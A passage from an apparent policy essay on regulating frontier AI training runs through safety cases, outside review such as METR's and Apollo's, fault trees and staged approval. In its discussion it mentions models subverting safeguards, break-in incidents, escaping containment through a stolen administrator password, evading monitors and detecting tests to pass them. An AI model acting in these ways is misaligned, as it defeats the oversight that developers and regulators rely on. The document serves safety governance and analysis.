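The submission's best-supported claim matters least to the risk of a catastrophe. The regulator could fairly let the company start the run, provided it has no internet access and stops at an early checkpoint, but the submission does not support releasing the model.

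### How outside review has gone

No regulator yet approves training runs, so the evidence on how review works comes from voluntary arrangements. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low.

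Their main reason was the models' limited capability, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Limited capability is reassuring about an existing model, but it is a poor reason to approve a training run, because the run is meant to produce a more capable one.

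A reviewer should also check whether Anthropic's arguments are independent of one another. The company judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, based on four arguments that each reach only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach a stronger conclusion is legitimate if they fail independently, but two of them rely on the company's past experience of training models, so one mistaken lesson from that experience could weaken both.

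In May, METR (2026) had reached a similarly split verdict on Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It criticised the report's use of a small survey of how staff used the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Under a rule that presumes a system unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, the report should have failed, even though its conclusion was probably right.

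METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions make METR's accompanying study harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others speed up.

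Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, some of its employees have close social ties to the companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review, although it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic publicly is evidence against the charge that the two are too close. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can't refuse permission for anything.

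Even so, preparing records for an outside reviewer can help a developer find incidents it missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Its staff noticed those tests while assembling transcripts for METR, and found the fourth incident in them.

OpenAI has introduced safety cases for its own training. Its September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. By November it also required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and said the new requirements were slowing its releases. OpenAI still makes the decisions, sometimes with review by an internal advisory group and oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

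It also signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. METR's work will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another assessor, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
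- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These are much easier to investigate than "will remain controllable", and the company in the invented file could adapt them. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised them the same access as employees.

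### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws behind the fire, and that the people responsible had wasted it.

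The people working on the Nimrod aircraft's safety case assumed it was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not disclose those figures when it handed over the work. The defence company QinetiQ, the independent adviser, still approved the work. Haddon-Cave's review recommended shorter documents that the people operating the aircraft would understand and use.

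The physicist Richard Feynman criticised the same reasoning after the Challenger disaster. In a passage that Wasil and colleagues quote, he warned that if a danger has not caused a catastrophe before, that does not guarantee it won't the next time, unless engineers completely understand it. An AI company makes this mistake if it cites a series of harmless training runs as its main evidence that a larger one is safe.

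A statement of confidence can discourage box-ticking, because someone has to defend it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an argument that a model was not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. They found reliable figures hard to produce, but the attempt could improve the safety case.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. A reviewer who is 95% confident in the sandbox proof, 90% in the fault tree's structure and 80% in the forecast may be only 65% confident that all three hold.

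### What five older industries do

The five industries that Touzet and colleagues compared, from nuclear power to finance, all combine firm guarantees with probabilities, so a regulator doesn't have to choose between the two. For example, the rules for large airliners don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and they also require catastrophic combinations of failures to be extremely improbable. Banks use models of their likely losses to work out how much capital they need, but they must also meet a minimum that doesn't depend on those models.

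Touzet and colleagues propose the same mixture for AI. Developers would model scenarios in detail, including the links between failures. Independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for deployment. A safety case could use the results but not replace the modelling, because a safety case does not aim to cover every scenario. The firm guarantees are harder to supply for neural networks, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into verifiable AI systems.

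A regulator could already use part of aviation's approach by assuming that the model will try to escape and rejecting any design in which one further failure would let it succeed. The original worked example passes this test because the model needs both a hole in the containment and a failure to stop the run. It fails once the tree includes a stolen administrator's password that defeats both the containment and the means of stopping the run. The reviewer can determine this from the cut sets without trusting any of the probabilities.

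### What a strict rule would do

Nobody can prove before a training run that the resulting model will be controllable, so a law requiring such proof for high-risk runs would ban them until someone could. The best argument for such a ban is the size of the danger. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who was speaking for himself, thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when they need to.

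Christiano argues for slowing down, not for compulsory proofs. But if the risk is anywhere near his estimate, even a long delay is justified, and a proof requirement would at least end once researchers solved the problem. However, they may never solve it in this form. A legislature that wants a ban should debate one openly instead of adopting a technical standard that nobody can meet.

A vague law that required only "appropriate safety analysis" would mostly produce documents, but these can be useful. METR could object to Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had put its argument in writing, and investigators can compare a written claim with the company's conduct. Buhl and colleagues value safety cases because developers can choose the methods that suit each system and the law doesn't have to change with every new technique.

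David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in 2026, argues that people need to look beyond specific rules or new laws to the companies' culture (quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). The Nimrod safety case supports his view, because three organisations took part in it and none of them stopped it from becoming a formality.

Other supporters of strict rules hope to draw research towards designs that people can prove safe. Wasil and colleagues expect that such designs might need more time or resources than today's methods, so companies would have little reason to adopt them unless governments required them above a certain level of capability. AI has also made proofs about software much cheaper, so a rule could now achieve more than it would have a few years ago. But requiring a proof doesn't guarantee that a method for producing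 one exists, and companies will tend to prove whichever acceptable claim is easiest.

The effect of requiring proofs depends mostly on which property the law requires developers to prove. Engineers can make real progress on proving that a cluster stops within a minute of an order, so requiring that proof would direct money to useful work. A sensible law would require proofs of halting and containment, on a timetable engineers can meet, and quantified analysis with outside review for other properties.

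For the companies, the main burden would probably be delay rather than engineers' time. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thinks the delay probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months.

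Competition makes such delays hard to sustain voluntarily. The third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk, a change Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants required of everyone. A law would remove much of the excuse for not delaying, because it would impose the same delay on every domestic rival, but it would not bind developers abroad. Amodei supports export controls on chips partly because he thinks they let democracies negotiate safety agreements from a stronger position.

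The regulator would also need people who can read a formal specification, people who can scrutinise a fault tree and people who understand how models behave in training. Few agencies employ all three. The division of labour that Touzet and colleagues propose would reduce the number of specialists the regulator needs but make it dependent on its auditors. It could choose the auditors itself and pay them from a levy on developers, which would answer part of Gyges's objection.

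### Approving a run in stages

Instead of approving a whole run at the start, a regulator could approve one stretch at a time. For the invented file, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the developer has to show | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Sandbox proof matched to the live settings; successful halt drills; a forecast for each checkpoint | Train to the first checkpoint without internet access |
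| Each checkpoint | Scores within the forecast range; monitor tested with containment deliberately broken; every incident explained | Train to the next checkpoint |
| Internal use | Tests of the finished model; a new fault tree for the tools and data it can now reach | Let employees use it under monitoring |
| Release | Evidence on misuse, including biological weapons | Offer it to the public |

Unlike OpenAI's own stage reviews, a public scheme would include approvals during the training run and leave the decision to someone outside the company.

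The main advantage is that reviewers can test each checkpoint as it appears, so the developer has evidence before it needs it and doesn't have to prove in advance that the finished model will be controllable. The delay can be modest. If a run takes 90 days and the developer pauses for two days at each of five checkpoints, the whole run takes about 11% longer. Testing a copy while training continues would avoid the delay, but training would then continue past the last approved checkpoint.

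Dividing a run into stages doesn't protect against a sudden jump in ability between two checkpoints, so the containment still has to hold throughout. A dangerous model may also pass every test if it can detect that it is being tested. After 80 days of expensive training, both the company and the regulator will be reluctant to stop, so they should agree on the stopping conditions before training starts, when neither has much to lose.

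The regulator could also require the permission to expire at each checkpoint. OpenAI's Control Room already withholds a model's output when a job has no valid permission. If that permission had an expiry date, a missed deadline or an unresolved dispute would stop the run automatically.
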